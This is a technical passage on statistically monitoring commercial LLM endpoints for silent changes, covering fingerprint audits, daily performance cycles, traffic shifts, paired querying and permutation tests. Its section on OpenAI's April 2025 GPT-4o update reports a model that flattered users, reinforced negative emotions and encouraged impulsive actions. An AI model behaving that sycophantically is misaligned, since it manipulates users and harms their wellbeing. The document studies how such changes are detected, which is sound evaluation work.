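In December, the monitor raised an alarm for a third provider, Parasail. Parasail's team confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved the model to a different hardware provider. The alarm was correct, but customers may not have noticed any difference.

Endpoints serving the same model can differ from each other even when each is steady. Over two days in November, the fingerprints from each of several Kimi K2 providers were closer to one another than to any other provider's. A customer who switches provider should therefore collect a new baseline sample.

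### Endpoints that differed from the published weights

A monitor that compares an endpoint only with its own past can't detect changes the provider made to the model before monitoring began. *Model Equality Testing* avoided this problem by comparing 31 Llama endpoints with the weights Meta had published. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, it failed an endpoint only if the endpoint's answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions.

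In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed their audits. They were all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoint gave less varied answers than Meta's weights did. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's endpoint repeatedly gave the same publisher and year, while Meta's version varied them. A lower temperature could cause this without any change to the weights. An accuracy score can easily miss such a change, because less varied answers may be just as accurate on average.

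On the audit's coding questions, the distance between two versions explained about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences. In some cases, two versions were far apart although both solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems. One gave plausible but incorrect code and the other gave nonsense, and both count as wrong in an accuracy score.

But passing the audit did not prove that a provider had left the model unmodified. All of Together's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. (The paper declares that one of the researchers co-founded Together.) The audit compared characters instead of tokens, which makes quantization harder to detect, and its requirement that answers differ from both reference versions reduced its power further.

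### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Companies' own accounts of their failures provide more information about harm than outside monitoring does. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and safety. Experts also tried it, and a small group of users received it in an A/B test. The test scores generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results.

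The company noticed the problem by monitoring usage and feedback over the following two days. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

A comparison of whole distributions would almost certainly have raised an alarm, but the alarm would have been of little use by itself, because OpenAI had retrained the model on purpose and every earlier update would have set it off too. A distance calculated for each prompt might have helped more by showing reviewers which answers had changed most, provided the prompts included some about emotional or impulsive decisions. Even then, someone would have had to overrule the favourable user data, and OpenAI declined to do that when the experts advised it to.

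OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, but has since promised to add one. An average score would probably have been enough to detect the change, because the update pushed behaviour in one direction. Outsiders can also track such scores. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, compared its October results for ChatGPT-5's API with results from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch, and found that the balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed. GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing procedure caused the reversal.

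### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

The three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were a different kind of failure, because Anthropic did not know Claude's behaviour had changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer outputs too often.

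Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the misrouting affected only 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent at its peak. The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed, but InfoQ reports that their complaints at first looked like normal variation. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a company notice that dates one of the Sonnet 4 problems from 5 August to 4 September.

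A distribution test might have caught the misrouting near its peak, but probably not at the start. The number of answers the test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests misrouted. If 250 answers would be enough when every request was misrouted, the test would need about 10,000 at a share of 16 per cent and nearly 4 million at 0.8 per cent.

Anthropic could have detected the misconfiguration much more easily by sending the same prompts to each group of servers and comparing their answers. Every answer from a misconfigured group would have come from the faulty set-up, so a few hundred answers might have been enough. This comparison also needs no old baseline, because all the answers are collected at the same time. Customers can't make it because they don't choose which server answers.

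Counting the odd characters would have worked better than measuring any distance. If one answer in 1,000 contains characters that a healthy system never produces, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such answer.

### Claude Code in 2026

The most similar case in 2026 is the decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in March and April. One of the three causes was a limit on reply length, which Anthropic had tested for several weeks without seeing a drop in any of its evaluations. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 per cent drop. It removed the limit four days after introducing it.

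Such a fall is hard to detect with a summary score. If a pass rate drops from 80 to 77 per cent, a test needs about 2,900 independent answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Comparing reply lengths would have needed far fewer answers, but would only have confirmed that a limit on length makes replies shorter.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so a monitor that sends single, fresh prompts would never have triggered it, whichever distance the monitor used to compare outputs. To find the bug, a monitor would have had to leave sessions idle, resume them and compare how often the tool forgot or repeated a step.

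At least one customer compared whole sessions. According to a post on the blog cozypet, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that performance had fallen below her earlier baseline. Real sessions cover the situations people care about, including idle ones. But the user's tasks also change from month to month, so an apparent drop in performance can come from a harder project rather than a worse model.

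### What an alarm leaves open

Only two of the alarms from logprob tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor have a confirmed cause. Together had switched to a new model, which replaced the product customers had chosen, and Parasail had switched to new hardware, which may have made no practical difference. Neither distance could be used to tell these changes apart. To judge the harm, a customer needs the old system's answers to relevant questions, and must store them in advance because the old system is usually gone by the time an alarm is raised.

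An observer can rule out some false alarms by sending the same prompts to an open model on their own machine. If the local model's answers and the endpoint's change at the same time, the fault is probably in the monitoring software. In principle, this check was possible for 34 of the 37 suspected changes that logprob tracking flagged, because they affected open models. The check doesn't help with closed models, or show whether a jump on the commercial endpoint is a lasting change or a temporary effect of heavy traffic.

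Missed changes are even harder to count. Kaplan's complaint that studies don't state their precision applies to several studies of deployed models, including the 2023 study of ChatGPT. If providers published dated logs of their changes, researchers could count how many alarms matched a real change and how many real changes raised no alarm.

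## Whether an unchanged system keeps the same output distribution

Some alarms on commercial endpoints may come from systems that nobody has changed. If a model answers differently at noon and at midnight, a test can correctly detect the difference, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the provider has replaced the model. Most of the tests described so far assume that an unchanged system keeps the same output distribution.

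### What a permutation test assumes

Stationarity is the assumption that an unchanged system keeps the same output distribution. Two related conditions are independence and exchangeability. Independence means that, for a given distribution, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the answers is equally probable, so their dates carry no information.

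A permutation test needs exchangeable data because it treats every ordering as equally likely. Independent answers from a stationary distribution are always exchangeable, but stationarity alone isn't enough. Suppose a provider has two kinds of server and randomly assigns a customer to one of them each morning. The model passes a test 80 per cent of the time on one kind and 70 per cent on the other. The odds are the same every morning, so the system is stationary. But a monitor that compares 200 answers from one day with 200 from another will often be comparing different kinds of server. It will raise an alarm in about 35 per cent of comparisons instead of the intended 5 per cent, even though two answers from the same day have a correlation of only about 0.013.

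The test doesn't require the answers to be independent. If the provider permanently assigned the customer to one server, all the customer's answers would share that server's quirks, but their order would still carry no information, so the test would work as intended.

### Three months of one physics question

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the model snapshot, the prompt and the temperature fixed. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and offered four statements about batteries and light bulbs, only one of which was correct. The model earned 0.25 for each statement it correctly accepted or rejected, so scores ran from 0 to 1.

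The 6,930 answers had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260, with no upward or downward trend. The researchers averaged each group of ten answers and then applied Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles and measures the strength of each. Six cycles passed their significance threshold. Together these cycles accounted for 20.3 per cent of the variance, and the highest and lowest points of their sum were 0.139 apart.

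Tschisgale and Wulff had expected a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. In a Fourier analysis, such a rhythm appears as cycles slightly faster and slightly slower than one a day:

1 + 1/7 cycles per day, or one every 21.0 hours

1 − 1/7 cycles per day, or one every 28.0 hours

The table shows the six cycles and the explanations that the researchers offer.

| Length of cycle | Share of variance | Explanation offered |
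|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 3.7% | Weekly cycle |
| 5.5 days | 3.1% | The same weekly cycle, blurred by limited resolution |
| 30.9 hours | 3.3% | The 28.0-hour cycle, blurred |
| 21.0 hours | 4.0% | The 21.0-hour cycle |
| 9.6 hours | 3.3% | Finer detail of the daily rhythm |
| 8.6 hours | 3.0% | Finer detail of the daily rhythm |

The significance threshold was lenient. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and set the threshold at each of about 88 frequencies so that 5 per cent of the shuffled series exceeded it. A series with no cycles would exceed the threshold at four or five frequencies on average, and at six or more about 28 per cent of the time if the frequencies were independent. The six cycles explain an average of 3.4 per cent of the variance each, so four or five false cycles of that strength would appear to explain about 15 per cent of it. A stricter test would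 compare the strongest cycle with the strongest one at any frequency in each shuffled series. The paper doesn't report such a test, and probably none of the six cycles would pass it.

The total variance also suggests that any cycles are small. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.260, averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.00676. The reported figures imply an actual variance of about 0.00686, so chance differences between answers account for nearly all of it. With 702 points in the series, this variance is uncertain by about 5 per cent, so small cycles remain possible, but cycles that make up a fifth of the variance are hard to reconcile with these figures.

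Some evidence favours a real rhythm. The theory most clearly predicts four cycle lengths (7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours), and two of them passed the threshold, which would happen by chance only about once in 70 times. The other matches are weaker evidence because the theory also allows any whole number of cycles per day plus or minus any whole number per week, and every frequency is fairly close to one of these combinations.

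Even if the rhythm in these data is real, it appears in one model's answers to one question, and its cause is unknown. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to quantized copies of the model. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this and propose repeating the experiment on a locally hosted model, which should have no such rhythm if server load is the cause.

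### Other measurements over hours and days

*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, in the same months. Agents using the model searched simulated particle collisions for signs of new physics, with 16 runs on each of five days. The average results barely changed, although responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. This counts slightly against the idea that load lowers quality, but 16 runs a day can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation between two days, and the swing in the other physics study was about half that.

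In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of 50,173 timed answers, collected from seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They checked whether correctness depended on when the answers were collected. In a statistical model that already accounted for the question and the route of access, the hour of the day explained at most another 0.11 per cent of the variance, and the day of the week at most another 0.04 per cent.

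The cycles in the physics study would account for about 2 per cent of the variance in single answers, because the figure of 20.3 per cent applies to averages of ten. This isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' result, because the total variance in their data includes the differences between easy and hard questions. Their check would also miss a daily rhythm that reversed at different times of the week, because the hourly effects would cancel. Tschisgale and Wulff describe a pattern close to this. Still, Wang and colleagues' study makes a large and simple effect of the hour unlikely for these systems.

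Daily scores can also vary by chance, especially when they are based on few tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) ran about 100 short tests on a range of models at the same hour each day, though it tested the most expensive models less often. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the scores rose and fell without a trend, and the leading models swapped places. *GardenBench* treats this as a sign that performance varies from day to day, but doesn't compare the fluctuations with what chance alone would produce. The two models that fluctuated most, both from DeepSeek, took only the 35 text-based tests, and using fewer tests makes a score noisier.

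In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) separated variation within a day from variation between days. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two sets of scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points.

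Vasilyev attributes that increase mainly to the order of the list, which changed every day but stayed the same within a day. One more day of news could hardly explain it. A monitor that used this design and shuffled individual answers could flag the effect of the order as a change in the model. As the gap between answers widened from one day to 25 days, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot, which changed in the middle of the month.

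Vasilyev also found that Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. On six days in the same month, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16 per cent longer. The provider may well have changed something in both cases, but anyone who took a baseline sample on those days would later have mistaken the model's normal behaviour for a change.

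### A baseline from the peak and a sample from the trough

Suppose the swing in the physics study is real, and a monitor collects its baseline sample at the peak, when the mean score is about 0.70, and a new sample at the trough, when the mean is about 0.56. W1 is never smaller than the difference between the means, so the W1 between the two underlying distributions is at least 0.139, even though nobody has changed the model.

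Comparing mean scores instead of using W1 doesn't help, because the means differ by 0.139. With 55 answers in each sample, this comparison would raise a false alarm about 80 per cent of the time. Collecting more answers at the same two times would make a false alarm more likely, because the two distributions really are different.

Tests of whole distributions, such as those based on W1, are sensitive to more than the average. This helps them detect a changed model, but it also makes them respond to more kinds of harmless fluctuation. For example, if answers became more varied at busy times but stayed just as good on average, W1 would rise and fall with the load while a mean score stayed the same.

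Kaplan's null test can measure this fluctuation only if its two samples come from different times, because two samples from the same hour would share any effect of that hour's conditions on the outputs.

### Batches, servers and conversations

Server load can affect outputs even if the provider doesn't deliberately lower quality at busy times, because busy periods bring larger batches, which slightly alter the arithmetic. Leshin and colleagues, citing work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, point out that customers can't control the load, so they can't remove this variation by fixing the settings. The changes in probability are probably tiny for most prompts. They would matter most to B3IT, which relies on tied tokens.

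Differences between servers matter when requests to the same server come in clumps, as in the example with two kinds of server. Wang and colleagues tested for a related problem, differences between accounts, by sending 200 questions about social bias three times from each of three accounts per system. They found no significant differences on any of four systems. ChatGPT came closest to significance, with accuracies from 90.7 to 93.9 per cent (p = 0.08).

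Answers within one conversation depend on each other much more strongly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single response and another 1,000 in separate calls. The researchers measured the W1 distance between these numbers and the requested distribution and tested whether the numbers could have come from it.

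When models generated all their numbers in a single response, the median model passed the test for one distribution in 15. When each number came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. For the uniform distribution, W1 was as low as about 0.01 in single responses but at least 0.15 in separate calls. Within a single response, a model can use its earlier numbers to spread out the later ones, but in separate calls it doesn't have them and keeps producing its most likely numbers.

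A baseline sample from one long response and a new sample from separate calls could be far apart even if the model hasn't changed. A thousand answers from one conversation are also not independent, so the safe choice in a permutation test is to shuffle whole conversations.

Zhao and colleagues describe the calls as independent draws from a stationary distribution. If that were right, the expected W1 could only fall or level off as the sample grew, but W1 rose gradually for the two models they followed up to 2,000 calls. The rise could be chance, or the services could have changed while the researchers were collecting the data.

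### A changed model or changed users

A company that monitors the answers its customers actually receive has a further difficulty, because the customers change too. The distribution of live outputs mixes the two:

share of output y = Σ over prompts (share of requests with that prompt × probability of y given that prompt)

Suppose a support tool's answers score 0.05 for toxicity on routine questions and 0.25 on angry complaints. If complaints rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the traffic, 20 per cent of the probability moves by 0.20, so W1 is 0.04 even though the model has not changed. The mean score also rises by 0.04.

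Sending the same prompts each time removes this effect, but a provider may recognise them as a test, a risk that Zhu and colleagues designed their audit to avoid. The prompts can also become outdated as customers start asking about other things.

The monitor should send fixed prompts through the same interface that customers use. Wang and colleagues gave identical prompts to chatbots and their corresponding APIs within seconds of each other, and the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API. Adding system prompts and changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably remove the gap between chatbot and API. Comparing an API baseline with a new chatbot sample could therefore show a fall in accuracy that no customer had experienced.

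Reweighting lets the monitor keep using live traffic. The monitor sorts prompts into types and gives each old answer a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share. In the example, the old answers to complaints get a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and the old answers to routine questions get 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The reweighted baseline then has the same toxicity distribution as the new traffic, and W1 falls to zero. However, reweighting reduces precision. With these weights, 1,000 old answers give about as much precision as 690 unweighted ones.

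This method works only where the old and new traffic overlap. If customers begin to ask about a product that didn't exist in March, there are no comparable March answers, so a monitor can't tell from those requests whether the model has changed. The request types must also capture the differences that affect the answers. If "complaint" is a single type and complaints have become angrier, the change in the users will still look like a change in the model.

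### Querying both versions at the same time

The cleanest remedy for a moving baseline is to query the old and new versions side by side, as Richter and colleagues do in their betting test. Anything that affects both versions equally then affects both samples. Wang and colleagues' software matches query times closely by opening a session for every system, waiting until all are ready, and then submitting the same prompt to all of them.

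The monitor should then swap the labels "old" and "new" only within each pair of answers. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements, enough for a permutation test. The output distribution may differ from pair to pair, as long as the two versions would have had the same distribution at the time of each pair.

Comparing a system with its old version requires the old version to be available and to run under the same conditions. A company choosing between two dated versions from one provider can usually arrange this, but a customer who suspects a silent replacement no longer has access to the old version. A local copy of an open model remains available, but the provider's load doesn't affect it, so daily variation in the endpoint's outputs would still look like a difference between the endpoint and the copy.

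### Matching times and shuffling whole days

Without an old version to query, a monitor can compare each new sample with a baseline from the same weekday and time of day. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 200 answers in each sample. If the week is divided into 56 three-hour slots and the monitor collects ten answers per slot each week, the baseline alone would take 20 weeks.

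Spreading both samples evenly over whole weeks is cheaper. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend this, with measurements at least daily and preferably hourly, and several answers each time. Daily and weekly cycles then average out, but a full comparison takes a week, and an unusual few days like those of Opus 5 can still distort one of the samples. GardenBench also prevents false alarms from a daily rhythm by measuring at a fixed hour, but it leaves the other 23 hours unmeasured.

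If answers from the same day resemble each other, the monitor can shuffle whole days instead of single answers. Vasilyev tested whether Sonnet 5 behaved differently on the six days with the later knowledge cutoff by comparing the real difference with the difference for each of the 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29. The p-value for comment length was below 0.0001.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends a related technique, the block bootstrap, which resamples whole runs of answers. It also recommends testing for drift even when the model version is fixed, but its own drift test covers only 36 minutes, so it provides almost no evidence about how often such drift occurs.

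Shuffling blocks reduces the test's power, because each block counts as a single observation. As with the word counts in the toy example, the monitor needs at least four blocks on each side of a suspected change to reach the 5 per cent level. If the blocks have to be whole weeks, it needs at least eight weeks of data.

The blocks must also be long enough. Shuffling days assumes that the days are exchangeable, but Sonnet's six unusual days fell into two runs, from 18 to 21 September and from 23 to 24 September. If a chatbot's behaviour varies slowly, so that neighbouring days are alike, such runs are more likely to look unusual by chance than the test assumes. Sliding the whole pattern of days along the calendar would keep the runs together, but would give only about 30 arrangements.

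### Change points and new baselines

A change-point method searches a series of measurements for the date that best divides it into "before" and "after". The search picks the largest difference it can find, so the monitor has to compare that difference with the largest one the same search finds in shuffled data. Vasilyev had noticed Opus 5's unusual days by looking at the data, so the p-values for that episode used the date of an outside event, the release of Opus 5.5, rather than one chosen from the data.

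These methods help distinguish a lasting change from a cycle, because a cycle returns to earlier values. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, the chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. For the rest of the month, the daily average was lower than on any day before the move. Vasilyev therefore advises treating the Mistral data as coming from two systems.

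The four-day rule that Chauvin and colleagues used with B3IT relies on a similar idea. It would have missed the unusual days in Opus 5's scores because they never came more than two in a row. The day-to-day comparison in the researchers' logprob monitor cancels a daily cycle but not a difference between Sunday and Monday.

After an alarm, the monitor needs a new baseline. Stability Monitor uses the latest fingerprint, which is quick. But a fingerprint that triggers an alarm is more likely than others to be unusual, so the ordinary fingerprints that follow may differ from it and trigger another alarm. If an endpoint's behaviour follows a strong daily cycle, the baseline could also alternate between the peak and the trough. Collecting a new baseline over several days, after the behaviour has settled, would reduce both problems.

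Replacing the baseline on a fixed schedule creates the opposite risk, that slow drift can pass unnoticed. Suppose a model's refusal rate falls from 90 per cent by one percentage point a week, and a monitor compares 200 answers each week with 200 from the week before. Each comparison has only about a 6 per cent chance of raising an alarm, hardly more than if nothing had changed. After ten weeks, a comparison with the original baseline would have an 80 per cent chance. Comparing with the original baseline every month or so is therefore worthwhile.

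### What an e-process still guarantees

An e-process limits false alarms as long as the two score distributions match at every step, even if both change over time. In Richter and colleagues' test, if a busy hour shifts both models' scores equally, each multiplier still averages 1 and the limit on false alarms holds. But if answers depend on earlier ones, they must do so in the same way for both models.

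With a fixed baseline, the guarantee no longer protects against alarms caused by the time of day. Suppose an unchanged model passes a test 70 per cent of the time at its daily peak and 63 per cent on average. An auditor compares new answers from all hours with a large baseline sample from the peak. If the auditor's bets multiply the wealth by 1.2 when only the old answer passes and by 0.8 when only the new one does, the wealth will typically reach 20 and trigger an alarm after about 600 prompts. The distributions do differ, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model has changed. Stability Monitor has the same weakness because its baseline is also fixed.

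A tolerance can restore the guarantee if the distance from the baseline stays within it at every hour. If the pass rate falls to 56 per cent at the trough, a tolerance of 0.14 would be enough. But a tolerance that large would also hide real changes. If an update lowered the pass rate by 10 percentage points at every hour, the auditor would almost certainly never get an alarm.
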